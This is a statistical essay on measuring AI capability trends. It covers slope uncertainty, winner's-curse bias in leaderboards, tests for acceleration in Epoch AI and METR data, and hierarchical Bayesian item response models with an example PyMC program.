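Doubling the length of a series cuts the standard error by a factor of about 2.8, because a longer series has more points and spreads them over more time.

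To claim acceleration, a forecaster has to compare two slopes, and both have errors. The difference between the slope of the last three AI models and that of the first five has a standard error of 0.77 logits a year. If progress doubled from 1 to 2 logits a year, this comparison would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Forcing the two lines to meet at the fifth AI model lowers the standard error to 0.62, still too high to detect the doubling reliably. With two more years of releases, the forecaster could compare eight AI models with eight, and the standard error would be 0.22, which is low enough.

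A long trend can therefore be well supported even when a claim about the past few months is not. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from models released in 2024 and 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as METR's original estimate. One of the trend lines it discusses is fitted only to models from 2025. A short series can reveal a change in trend if the change is large enough, but the estimated doubling time needs a wide uncertainty interval.

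Treating the scores as exact doesn't always make that interval too narrow, because ordinary regression estimates the error from the scatter of the points around the line, which includes independent noise. But three points give very little information about scatter, so a 95% interval extends 12.7 estimated standard errors on each side, compared with 2.4 for eight points.

### Noise and real scatter

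AI models would not lie exactly on a line even if testers could measure them perfectly. Some developers are ahead of others, and some training runs are lucky. Lewis and Linzer (2005), in *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates*, split the distance between a point and the line into sampling error and a real deviation. If every score has the same error variance $\omega^2$, the variance of the real deviations is approximately

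$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{real}}=\frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{N-2}-\omega^2$$

for a line through $N$ points. If the eight AI models have a residual standard deviation of 0.39 logits and a measurement error of 0.25, the real scatter is about 0.30. The slope's standard error is then 0.24, not 0.15, and perfect measurement would only reduce it to 0.19.

Each score in a trend fit should be weighted by $1/(\sigma^2_{\text{real}}+\omega_i^2)$, where $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the real scatter around the trend and $\omega_i$ is the score's measurement error. The obvious weight, $1/\omega_i^2$, is right only if all the scatter is measurement error. On a 500-item benchmark, it gives a score of 50% about 5.3 times the weight of a score of 95%, but with real scatter of 0.30 the correct ratio is only 1.35. In simulations, Lewis and Linzer found that weighting by $1/\omega_i^2$ beats an unweighted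 fit only when sampling error makes up roughly 80% to 90% or more of the residual variance. Otherwise it usually does more harm than good and can give misleading standard errors.

### How bias gets into a trend

Ceilings are one source of bias, because they can make steady progress look like a slowdown. A model series that starts at 50% and gains 1 logit a year will score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in the next four years, so its yearly gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3. Fitting the trend line to logits removes this effect, unless wrong answer keys put the real ceiling below 100%.

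Changing the test set-up partway through the series can also bias the slope. The 11-point scaffold effect that Epoch AI found for GPT-5 could turn a score of 59% into 70%, a rise of 0.48 logits. If testers adopt a scaffold with that effect after the fourth of the eight AI models, the slope through all eight will be 0.37 logits a year too high. If they adopt it just before the seventh, the slope through the last three will be 0.96 logits a year too high. A steady rate of 1 logit a year would then appear to have roughly doubled recently.

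Many trend studies plot only the AI models that set a record, and this choice also affects the trend line. If errors are normally distributed, the best score among five equally good AI models is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above their true level, and the best among ten 1.54, according to a University of Washington table. With a standard deviation of 0.25 logits, the best of five would be 0.29 logits too high, equal to three to four months of progress at 1 logit a year.

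*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 3,000 items. The expected top score was 91.7%. It fell to 91.4% when the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, because chance then made their scores differ less. An inflated top score can also hide real progress. In the simulation with independent errors, a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% had only a 10% chance of matching the expected top score.

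For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of an AI model to Chatbot Arena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. A developer who can test both copies and publish only the better score still benefits from the gap.

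If every record is too high by the same amount, the slope doesn't change. But competition has grown, and a record set among more contenders tends to be inflated more. If the expected inflation rose steadily over the 21 months of the example, from zero with one contender to 0.38 logits with ten equally good ones, the slope would be about 0.2 logits a year too high.

One remedy is shrinkage. Møllersen and Holsbø applied a version of it to a contest with 3,558 teams and lowered the estimate for the best classifier from 91.2% to 90.5%. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes how to calculate a valid interval for a winner even when the candidates' errors are correlated. A forecaster can also avoid much of the problem by choosing which AI models to plot before looking at their scores.

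### Searching for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a break in the trend of its capabilities index from December 2021 to December 2025. The researchers kept the 17 AI models that had set a record and fitted two connected line segments, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year.

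Resampling the AI models and repeating the analysis gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes, which supports acceleration but leaves its size uncertain. The interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

The bootstrap changed which AI models were in the data but kept their scores fixed, so it did not account for the scores' error bars, which are much wider for older AI models. GPT-4's interval was 114.6 to 132.7, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 151.5 to 158.4. A rough check can assume independent errors of about 5 points before the break and 2 after it. With the 17 records about three months apart, the eight-model arithmetic then gives the difference between the slopes a standard error of 3.3 points a year. The observed difference of 7.1 is about twice that, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the older AI models. Shared errors would change this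 estimate.

A search over dates also makes it easier to find a break by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for this in *TasteVal*. They fitted separate lines before and after each possible date and calculated an F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one. They then compared the largest F-statistic with those from 3,000 simulated series that had no break.

For the compute multiplier, the largest F-statistic was 26.5, with a p-value below 0.001. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0 after December 2025. This is also evidence against the plateau projected in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, although the two papers measure different things. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the break date again in every bootstrap sample and got a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time. The interval would have been 2.3 to 4.8 months if they had kept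 the date fixed.

They also tested a second metric from the same runs, the AI model's final score relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time. Its largest F-statistic was 7.2, which with 17 AI models would give a p-value of about 0.008 if the date had been chosen in advance. The p-value was 0.12 after accounting for the search over dates, so they kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

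The same experiments therefore show a clear acceleration on one metric but no significant one on the other. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the spacing of scores on such scales depends on modelling assumptions. If so, a bend in the trend may come partly from the choice of scale. Better error bars can show that the bend is not due to chance, but not which scale is right.

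### Epoch AI's test on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more broadly, on four measures:

- its own capabilities index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives an AI model five attempts to submit working code without external tools.

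The researchers built the two new indices with item response theory, which estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. For WeirdML, they first rescaled each accuracy so that the guessing rate became 0 and the highest achievable score became 1. They also set any result below the guessing rate to 0. Because this raises unlucky scores but leaves lucky ones unchanged, AI models that only guess will score slightly above zero on average.

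They prepared four versions of each dataset. One kept only record-setting AI models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two converted the records into daily values, and one of these interpolated between records so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each dataset, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It compared them by fitting each curve to the early data, measuring its errors on later releases, then adding one observation and repeating. The main criterion was the error over the next six months. This is a fairer test than measuring how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to, which favors more flexible curves.

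Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit them best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. The dataset also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the early slope is uncertain and the test could easily miss a real break.

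The three positive results are not fully independent. They cover many of the same AI models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that a shared measurement artefact, rather than faster progress, explains why Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024. Agreement between different ways of preparing the data does not rule out such an artefact, because they all start from the same scores.

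Epoch AI's treatment of uncertainty has a similar gap. The fits give every score equal weight and ignore its error bar. To see which curves were close to the best, the researchers dropped one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the daily data, and counted a curve as competitive if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. They describe this method as approximate, not a formal statistical test. It shows whether the result depends on a few AI models, but not whether errors in all the scores at once would change the ranking of the curves. Testing that would require redrawing all the scores many times, preserving the errors they share, and comparing the curves again each time.

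## Hierarchical models that represent each source of noise, 2025 to 2026

A Bayesian hierarchical model can supply these redrawn scores. The analyst specifies how each source of error affects the marks. Sampling software produces several thousand sets of possible values for all the unknowns, such as abilities, item difficulties and configuration effects. Values that better fit the data and the starting assumptions appear more often. Each set includes an ability for every AI model, so an error that several AI models share shifts their abilities together. Fitting the trend to each set in turn shows how far the measurement errors could move it.

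These methods come from education and the social sciences. The forum post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* traces their use for AI back to a 2017 proposal by Hernández-Orallo. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package for them that the UK AI Security Institute released that year. In February 2026, NIST published an analysis that used them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, its hierarchical model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it needed more assumptions about the data.

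### From a marked answer to an ability

Let $x_{mi}$ be 1 if AI model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_{mi}$ be the probability of a correct answer. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), is

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi})=\theta_m-b_i$$

where $\theta_m$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, both in logits. If the two are equal, the AI model has a 50% chance. If ability is one logit higher, the chance is 73%.

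The two-parameter model gives each item a slope $a_i$ as well:

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi})=a_i(\theta_m-b_i)$$

The slope determines how sharply an item separates strong AI models from weak ones. A model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if the slope is 2, and a 62% chance if it is 0.5. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that many items with low slopes had wrong labels.

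The statistical model is hierarchical when it treats the item difficulties as draws from a common distribution, such as $b_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_b^2)$, and estimates the spread $\sigma_b$ together with the other parameters. An item that few AI models have tried then gets an estimated difficulty near the average until more answers come in. Human ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for these estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and the difficulty for AI models.

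The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. The analyst must therefore fix an origin and a unit, for example by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1.

An item gives the most information about an AI model's ability when the item's difficulty matches that ability. The item's Fisher information is $a_i^2\,p_{mi}(1-p_{mi})$, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all items. With slopes of 1, fifty items that an AI model has a 50% chance of solving give about as much information as 263 items that it has a 95% chance of solving.

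*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses this to choose items. It fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then tested new AI models one item at a time, always picking the item with the most information at the current estimate of ability. With ten items per benchmark, the method cut the error in predicting an AI model's rank on a related benchmark from 20.0 places to 10.1, compared with an earlier way of choosing items. It also cut the variation between successive training checkpoints by more than half. On MMLU, it beat random selection while using one-fiftieth as many items. However, the tests covered six AI models during training, and the item difficulties were estimated from other models of that period. Applying these difficulties to a much stronger AI model assumes that the same items would still be the hard ones.

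Estimating item difficulties also requires many different AI models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show in simulations that the error in an item's estimated difficulty and slope falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of AI models. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't count as adding another model.

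Fractional responses provide more information from each AI model. When the software reports the probability an AI model gave to the correct option, that number replaces the right-or-wrong mark. In one simulation that started with 100 AI models with ordinary marks, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with ordinary marks. The method can combine both formats on one scale, so it can also include the many commercial AI models that don't reveal their probabilities.

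Right-or-wrong marks and probabilities don't always measure the same thing. Suppose an AI model assigns a 60% probability to the correct option on every question. Its average probability is 60%, but its accuracy is 100% because it always ranks the correct option as most likely. For 22 AI models that appeared on two MMLU leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu found that right-or-wrong marks generally gave higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Most of the gap in average scores disappeared when they converted the probabilities into marks.

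### Configurations, runs and wrong keys

The next layer adds the circumstances of the test. For configuration $c$ and run $r$,

$$\text{logit}(p_{micr})=a_i(\theta_m-b_i)+\gamma_c+\delta_{mc}+\rho_r$$

The term $\gamma_c$ is the shift a configuration gives every AI model, $\delta_{mc}$ is how much better or worse the configuration suits AI model $m$ in particular, and $\rho_r$ is luck that affects a whole run. Each has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation. A scaffold that raises one AI model's score from 59% to 70% and does not change the others' scores would appear as a $\delta_{mc}$ of about 0.48.

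The model also needs a term for groups of related items or prompts. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, find the groups automatically from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On tests of resistance to hostile prompts, their hierarchical model reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

The earlier formula for wrong keys, with a share $w$ of them and a probability $g$ of matching one, turns $p_{micr}$ into the probability of a mark of 1:

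$$q_{micr}=(1-w)\,p_{micr}+w\,g$$

This term keeps a single failure from counting too heavily against a strong AI model. Suppose an AI model fails an easy item, and the analyst wants to know whether its chance of success was 99.9% or 95%. Without label error, the failure is 50 times more likely at 95% than at 99.9%. If 3% of keys are wrong and $g$ is zero, it is only about 2.5 times more likely, because a wrong key could well explain the failure in either case.

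### Ability over time

The top layer describes how ability changes with the release date $t_m$, in years:

$$\theta_m=\alpha+\beta t_m+u_m$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability on the trend line at date zero, $\beta$ is progress per year, and $u_m$ is the AI model's own deviation from the trend. The standard deviation of these deviations, $\tau$, measures the real scatter around the trend. Education researchers use similar statistical models for students. *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) splits each student's ability into a trend for the whole cohort and a personal deviation that changes over time.

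This program for PyMC, a Python package for Bayesian statistics, fits all the layers together:

```python
import pymc as pm

# One row per marked answer: x is 1 or 0, and m, i, c, r are the numbers of
# the AI model, item, configuration and run (M, I, C and R of them in total).
# t holds the M release dates, in years from their average.

with pm.Model() as layered:
    # Trend, and each AI model's deviation from it
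    alpha = pm.Normal("alpha", 0, 2)
    beta = pm.Normal("beta", 0, 2)
    tau = pm.HalfNormal("tau", 1)
    u = pm.StudentT("u", nu=4, mu=0, sigma=1, shape=M)
    theta = pm.Deterministic("theta", alpha + beta * t + tau * u)

    # Difficulties sum to 0; slopes have a geometric mean of 1
    sd_b = pm.HalfNormal("sd_b", 2)
    b = pm.ZeroSumNormal("b", sigma=sd_b, shape=I)
    a = pm.math.exp(pm.ZeroSumNormal("log_a", sigma=0.5, shape=I))

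    # Shifts: configuration, its match with the AI model, and run
    sd = pm.HalfNormal("sd", 0.5, shape=3)
    gamma = sd[0] * pm.Normal("gamma_z", 0, 1, shape=C)
    delta = sd[1] * pm.Normal("delta_z", 0, 1, shape=(M, C))
    rho = sd[2] * pm.Normal("rho_z", 0, 1, shape=R)

    # Share of wrong keys, and how often answers match them
    w = pm.Beta("w", 3, 57)
    g = pm.Beta("g", 2, 3)

    p = pm.math.sigmoid(a[i] * (theta[m] - b[i])
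                        + gamma[c] + delta[m, c] + rho[r])
    q = (1 - w) * p + w * g
    pm.Bernoulli("mark", p=q, observed=x)
    fit = pm.sample(target_accept=0.95)
```

The lines that name a distribution without any data are priors, which describe the values considered plausible before the fit. For example, the prior for `w` has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 3 points. An analyst who has an audit of the benchmark should use its result instead. The deviations have a Student-t distribution, which allows occasional large jumps.

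The program simplifies label error by applying `w` to each answer separately, although a wrong key affects every answer to its item. With many runs per item, a better program would treat the key as either right or wrong for all of an item's answers, and average over the two cases.

An analyst has to check that the sampler worked before using its output. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running four independent chains of samples and comparing them. The statistic $\hat R$ should be close to 1, which means the chains agree.

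### When only a score and its standard error exist

Most forecasters have no item-level answers. They can still use the top layer by treating each published score as a noisy measurement of ability:

$$y_m\sim\text{Normal}(\theta_m,\,s_m^2),\qquad \theta_m\sim\text{Normal}(\alpha+\beta t_m,\,\tau^2)$$

Here $y_m$ is the score and $s_m$ is its standard error, both in logits. A score of 70% on 500 items becomes 0.85 with a standard error of 0.10. In the program, the forecaster keeps the trend block and replaces the rest with one line, `pm.Normal("score", mu=theta, sigma=s, observed=y)`. Lewis and Linzer's weights for a trend line follow from these two formulas, because the variance of a score around the trend is $s_m^2+\tau^2$.

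The published standard error is often too small for this purpose because it usually covers only error from the items. If configurations add an independent error of 0.3 logits, the correct $s_m$ for the example is $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.3^2}$, or 0.32. The short version also treats errors as independent between AI models. For scores near 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation fails, the forecaster should model the number of correct answers with a binomial distribution.

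### More variation than independent attempts would produce

Suppose a tester collects $K$ answers from an AI model on each item and counts the correct ones. If the answers are independent and the fitted probability $q$ of a correct answer is right, the count has a binomial distribution. Real counts often vary more than a binomial distribution would.

The beta-binomial distribution allows for the extra variation. For each pair of AI model and item, it first draws a success probability from a Beta distribution with mean $q$ and then uses that probability for all $K$ answers. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how close the drawn probabilities stay to $q$. The variance of the share of correct answers is

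$$\frac{q(1-q)}{K}\left(1+\frac{K-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

The bracket is the same design effect as for grouped items, with a correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$ between answers to the same item. With $q=0.7$, ten answers and $\kappa=4$, the bracket is 2.8. The standard deviation rises from 14.5 to 24.2 points, and the ten answers give only as much information as 3.6 independent ones. Even unlimited answers to the item would give no more information than five independent ones. With a single answer per item, the bracket is 1 for any $\kappa$, so one run contains no information about overdispersion.

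*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026 workshop) added a single $\kappa$ to a hierarchical Rasch model and applied it to AIME 2025 and to Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. On both, the beta-binomial version fitted the data much better than the binomial one, and conventional methods substantially understated the uncertainty. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995.

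The stable ranking offers little reassurance because the order could hardly have come out differently. An ordinary Rasch model always ranks systems by their total scores if they answer the same items the same number of times, and adding $\kappa$ mostly changes the width of the intervals. The wider intervals matter for judging whether one system is better than the next.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern on a test of finding known software flaws. It compared statistical models by how well they predicted left-out results, measured in log probability. The Rasch model with a beta-binomial scored 155 higher than the one with a binomial, with a standard error of 21. Adding a slope for each item didn't improve the predictions, so the simpler Rasch form was enough for those data.

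A better fit with a low $\kappa$ can occur even when runs are consistent, because an AI model can have particular strengths and weaknesses that a single ability doesn't describe. Suppose the Rasch model gives an AI model a 50% chance on each of two items, and in four runs the AI model solves one item every time and the other never. The results are the same in every run, but four out of four and none out of four are both unlikely for a fair coin, so the fit will show overdispersion. In that case, new items would reduce the error in the AI model's estimated ability, but more runs would not.

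The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified varied between runs about as much as independent tasks would predict, so strengths and weaknesses on particular items are the more likely explanation there. The 18.6-point spread of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K must have come from an effect on whole runs, which $\rho_r$ represents. To estimate both effects, a tester has to keep the runs separate and add a term for each pair of AI model and item. If the tester pools all the runs into counts, the last line of the likelihood becomes `pm.BetaBinomial("count", alpha=q*kappa, beta=(1-q)*kappa, n=K, observed=y)`, with a prior for `kappa` and no `rho`.

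### Shrinkage by hand

A hierarchical fit pulls each noisy score toward the value that the rest of the data suggests. Suppose the trend predicts an index value of 60 for a new AI model, with a standard deviation of 3 that covers both the uncertainty of the line and the real scatter around it. The AI model scores 66, with a standard error of 3. The best estimate is an average of the two numbers, weighted by one over their variances:

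$$\hat\theta=\frac{60/3^2+66/3^2}{1/3^2+1/3^2}=63$$

The two sources are equally precise, so the estimate lies halfway between them. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1/9+1/9}$, or 2.1.

If the tester leaves the configuration out of the calculation and reports a standard error of 2, the score gets a weight of $9/(9+4)$, or 69%, and the estimate rises to 64.2.

| Standard error used | Weight of the score | Estimate | 95% interval |
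|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 64.2 | 60.9 to 67.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 63.0 | 58.8 to 67.2 |
| 5 | 26% | 61.6 | 56.5 to 66.6 |

The estimate moves by only 1.2 points, but the interval no longer includes 60. An AI model that may well be on the trend now seems clearly ahead of it. If the same mistake affects every score, the fit also attributes some measurement noise to real differences between AI models, which makes $\tau$ too large.

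The same arithmetic works for counts. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to compare sets of instructions for an agent after at most 16 attempts each. If earlier results suggest a success rate of 70% and carry as much weight as ten attempts, a set that succeeds in 16 out of 16 gets an estimate of $(7+16)/(10+16)$, or 88%. The paper calculates the weight from the data. When the sets differ no more than chance would explain, the calculated weight goes to infinity and every set would get the same estimate, so the paper caps the weight at 100 attempts.

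### Which data separate the layers

Writing a term into the program doesn't give the data any power to estimate it. Each layer needs a particular kind of variation in the tests:

| To estimate … | the data must include … |
|---|---|
| abilities and difficulties | several AI models on the same items |
| slopes | many AI models with a wide range of abilities |
| run-to-run variance | repeated runs in the same configuration |
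| the shift from a configuration | the same AI models in several configurations |
| how well a configuration suits an AI model | several AI models in several configurations, with repeated runs |
| label error | an audit that includes items the AI models passed |
| real scatter around the trend | many AI models with trustworthy standard errors |

A single run in one configuration can't separate ability from configuration shift and run luck. A score of 70% only fixes their sum, at about 0.85 logits relative to the items. An ability of 0.85 with no shifts fits that score perfectly, and so does an ability of 0.45 with a scaffold that adds 0.4. The program still reports a value for each term, but the split comes entirely from the priors.

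The extra terms are useful even then, because they widen the interval for ability. If the items contribute an error of 0.10 logits, and the priors allow standard deviations of 0.3 for the configuration shift and 0.1 for the run shift, the standard error of the ability is 0.33 logits, or about 7 points at a score of 70%. Leaving the terms out assumes that both shifts are exactly zero. The 0.3 is also an assumption, and experiments on other AI models are the best available basis for it.

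In agent benchmark data, the AI model's effect on scores is often hard to separate from the scaffold's. If every developer tests only in its own scaffold, no analysis can separate the two. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the combination of model and scaffold as the test taker, because an ability estimate otherwise includes some of the scaffold's effect.

Marks alone can't show whether an item that every AI model fails is very hard or has a wrong answer key. The estimated slopes and difficulties also depend on which models took the test. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data, 121 of the 270 questions in high school mathematics had a slope of zero. Those questions didn't distinguish between the mostly small, open-weight AI models in the sample, but they might distinguish between stronger ones.

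Average scores alone don't contain enough information to fit these layers, so testers need to publish item-level answers together with the settings. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a public collection for such results. It also reports IRT models fitted to several of the datasets, in which the items of Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were harder and varied more in difficulty than those of GPQA-Diamond.

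### Can a trend in the prior hide a real jump?

Shrinking scores toward a trend is a good idea if AI models follow the trend. But an AI model that departs from it may be the one that matters most, and the fit will pull its score toward the trend too. With normal distributions, the fraction of the distance that the fit removes doesn't depend on how far the score is from the trend. In the example with a standard error of 3, a score of 75 would become 67.5.

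Heavy-tailed deviations reduce the problem. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation has more probability far from the centre, so large jumps are less surprising. The analyst could also give the measurement errors heavy tails, to allow for an occasional broken test set-up. The choice has little effect on a score of 66 and a large one on a score of 75:

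| Assumption | Estimate for a score of 66 | Estimate for a score of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| both normal | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| heavy tails for the AI models' deviations | 62.6 | 71.4 |
| heavy tails for the measurement errors | 63.4 | 63.6 |

Given the same score of 75, one analyst would announce a breakthrough and another would suspect a mistake in the test. Deciding who is right would take more evidence, such as a rerun in a different set-up or a result on another benchmark.

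Another remedy is to leave out the release dates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its capabilities index uses only benchmark results and makes no assumption about how capability relates to time. A forecaster can then fit trends to the sampled abilities. This avoids a circular argument, in which the analyst shrinks the abilities toward a straight line and then cites how closely they follow it. The drawback is that AI models with few scores keep very wide intervals.

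The shape of the trend is also an assumption. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a two-parameter model to METR's task results, using four trend shapes. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### One ability or several

All the formulas so far assume that a more able AI model is more likely to solve every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, tested this on the marks of 1,348 AI models for 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) gives each AI model a position $z_m$ and each item a position $v_i$ on a two-dimensional map:

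$$\text{logit}(p_{mi})=\theta_m-b_i-\lVert z_m-v_i\rVert$$

The last term is the distance between the AI model and the item, so an AI model does better on nearby items than its ability alone would predict.

Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. On a task called Web of Lies, one AI model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% are nearly the same, and each is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

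Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each AI model does on items that share a correct answer. Two AI models got nearly the same number of items right (3,253 and 3,239) but differed on 2,158 items. When the researchers left the new term out of the score, one model fell from rank 396 to 814 and the other rose from 344 to 97, leaving them 717 places apart.

This is strong evidence that one number leaves out a lot. The map also improved predictions of held-out marks, even after the researchers had allowed for differences between tasks and correct answers. The evidence that the ordinary ranking was wrong is weaker. In a separate test of 17 AI models, removing the term for correct answers reduced the ranking's agreement with one based on scoring the options' full text (the rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88). The median AI model in the main data moved 61 places out of 1,348, much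 less than the two in the example.

Other studies disagree about how many abilities to use. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* reports better results with one ability per benchmark than with several abilities per AI model or one ability for all six benchmarks. By contrast, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than one. Its data cover puzzles, science exams and agent tasks, and include human test takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science hard. One ability may be enough for similar AI models on a narrow benchmark, but it becomes less plausible as the tests and test takers become more varied.

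A trend in a single ability score tracks a weighted average of several skills, and the available benchmarks determine the weights. If new benchmarks mostly test the skills that are improving fastest, the trend line will get steeper even if every skill improves at a constant rate. Fitting a separate trend for each skill avoids this but needs more data.

### When there is too little data

In the four-axis index, only 6% of the table of test takers and benchmarks has an entry, and the average test taker has about six scores. With so little data and no further assumptions, repeated runs of the sampler settled on different sets of abilities, so the developers added two priors. One requires human experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and the other makes it more probable that each release in a family of AI models improves on the last. All ten runs then found the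 same four abilities, but six runs placed some human groups and older AI models differently from the other four runs. Like any prior that assumes a trend, the second one can partly hide a release that got worse.

Priors can have a strong effect even with thousands of answers, if the answers fall into only a few groups. For example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates as 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Those estimates are secure, but the spread between domains is estimated from only two domains. The prior gave that spread a 95% chance of being below 0.2 logits, while the two domains are about 1.8 logits apart. The interval for overall performance therefore depends heavily on a prior that is inconsistent with the data.

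A prior predictive check would have caught this. The analyst draws values from the priors, simulates benchmark results from them and checks whether the results are plausible. Here, nearly all the simulated pairs of domains would have been much closer together than the real ones. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such checks. Repeating the fit with a wider prior is also worthwhile, because it shows which conclusions depend heavily on the prior.

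*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that when the amount of data varied, hierarchical estimates of how reasoning effort affects agents' scores changed a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole groups. This stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it doesn't prove that the data are sufficient. Some of it comes from priors, which stay the same when there is less data, and a wrong prior would give equally stable wrong estimates.

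The equivalence test that Luettgau and colleagues suggest is unreliable for small samples. It treats two AI models as equivalent if the interval of one lies completely inside the interval of the other, and an AI model with only five answers has such a wide interval that almost any rival's would fit inside it. A sounder method is to calculate the difference in ability for each sampled set of values, and to call the AI models equivalent only if nearly all the differences are too small to matter.

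After the fit, a posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted values. It should use features that the statistical model could get wrong, such as the spread between runs, the number of items that every AI model fails, or the size of the largest jump above the trend. A related check on the four-axis index showed that its intervals were wider than the data required. The index's developers also propose fitting it to an older snapshot of the data and comparing its forecasts with later releases, which would test the trend layer directly.

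## Epoch's capabilities index, 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) uses average scores because item-level answers are hard to get for many benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single item and an AI model's average score as partial credit on that item.

Epoch AI built the index to deal with two problems. The first is that benchmarks saturate. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on Winogrande. The second is that few AI models are tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the late 2025 paper behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

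AI models that have taken two benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulties. Suppose one AI model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, and a second AI model has taken only the new one and scored 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the first AI model's ability is 2.2 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the new one's. The second AI model's ability equals the new benchmark's difficulty, so it is 4.4 logits above the old one's, and its predicted score there is about 99%. The 4.4-logit gap between the benchmarks is estimated entirely from the first AI model's two scores. To get enough overlap, the researchers left out AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

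### The first version

The equation is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a benchmark in place of the item:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The researchers fixed Winogrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which left 253 unknown values. They fitted these by least squares, with a penalty that discourages extreme values.

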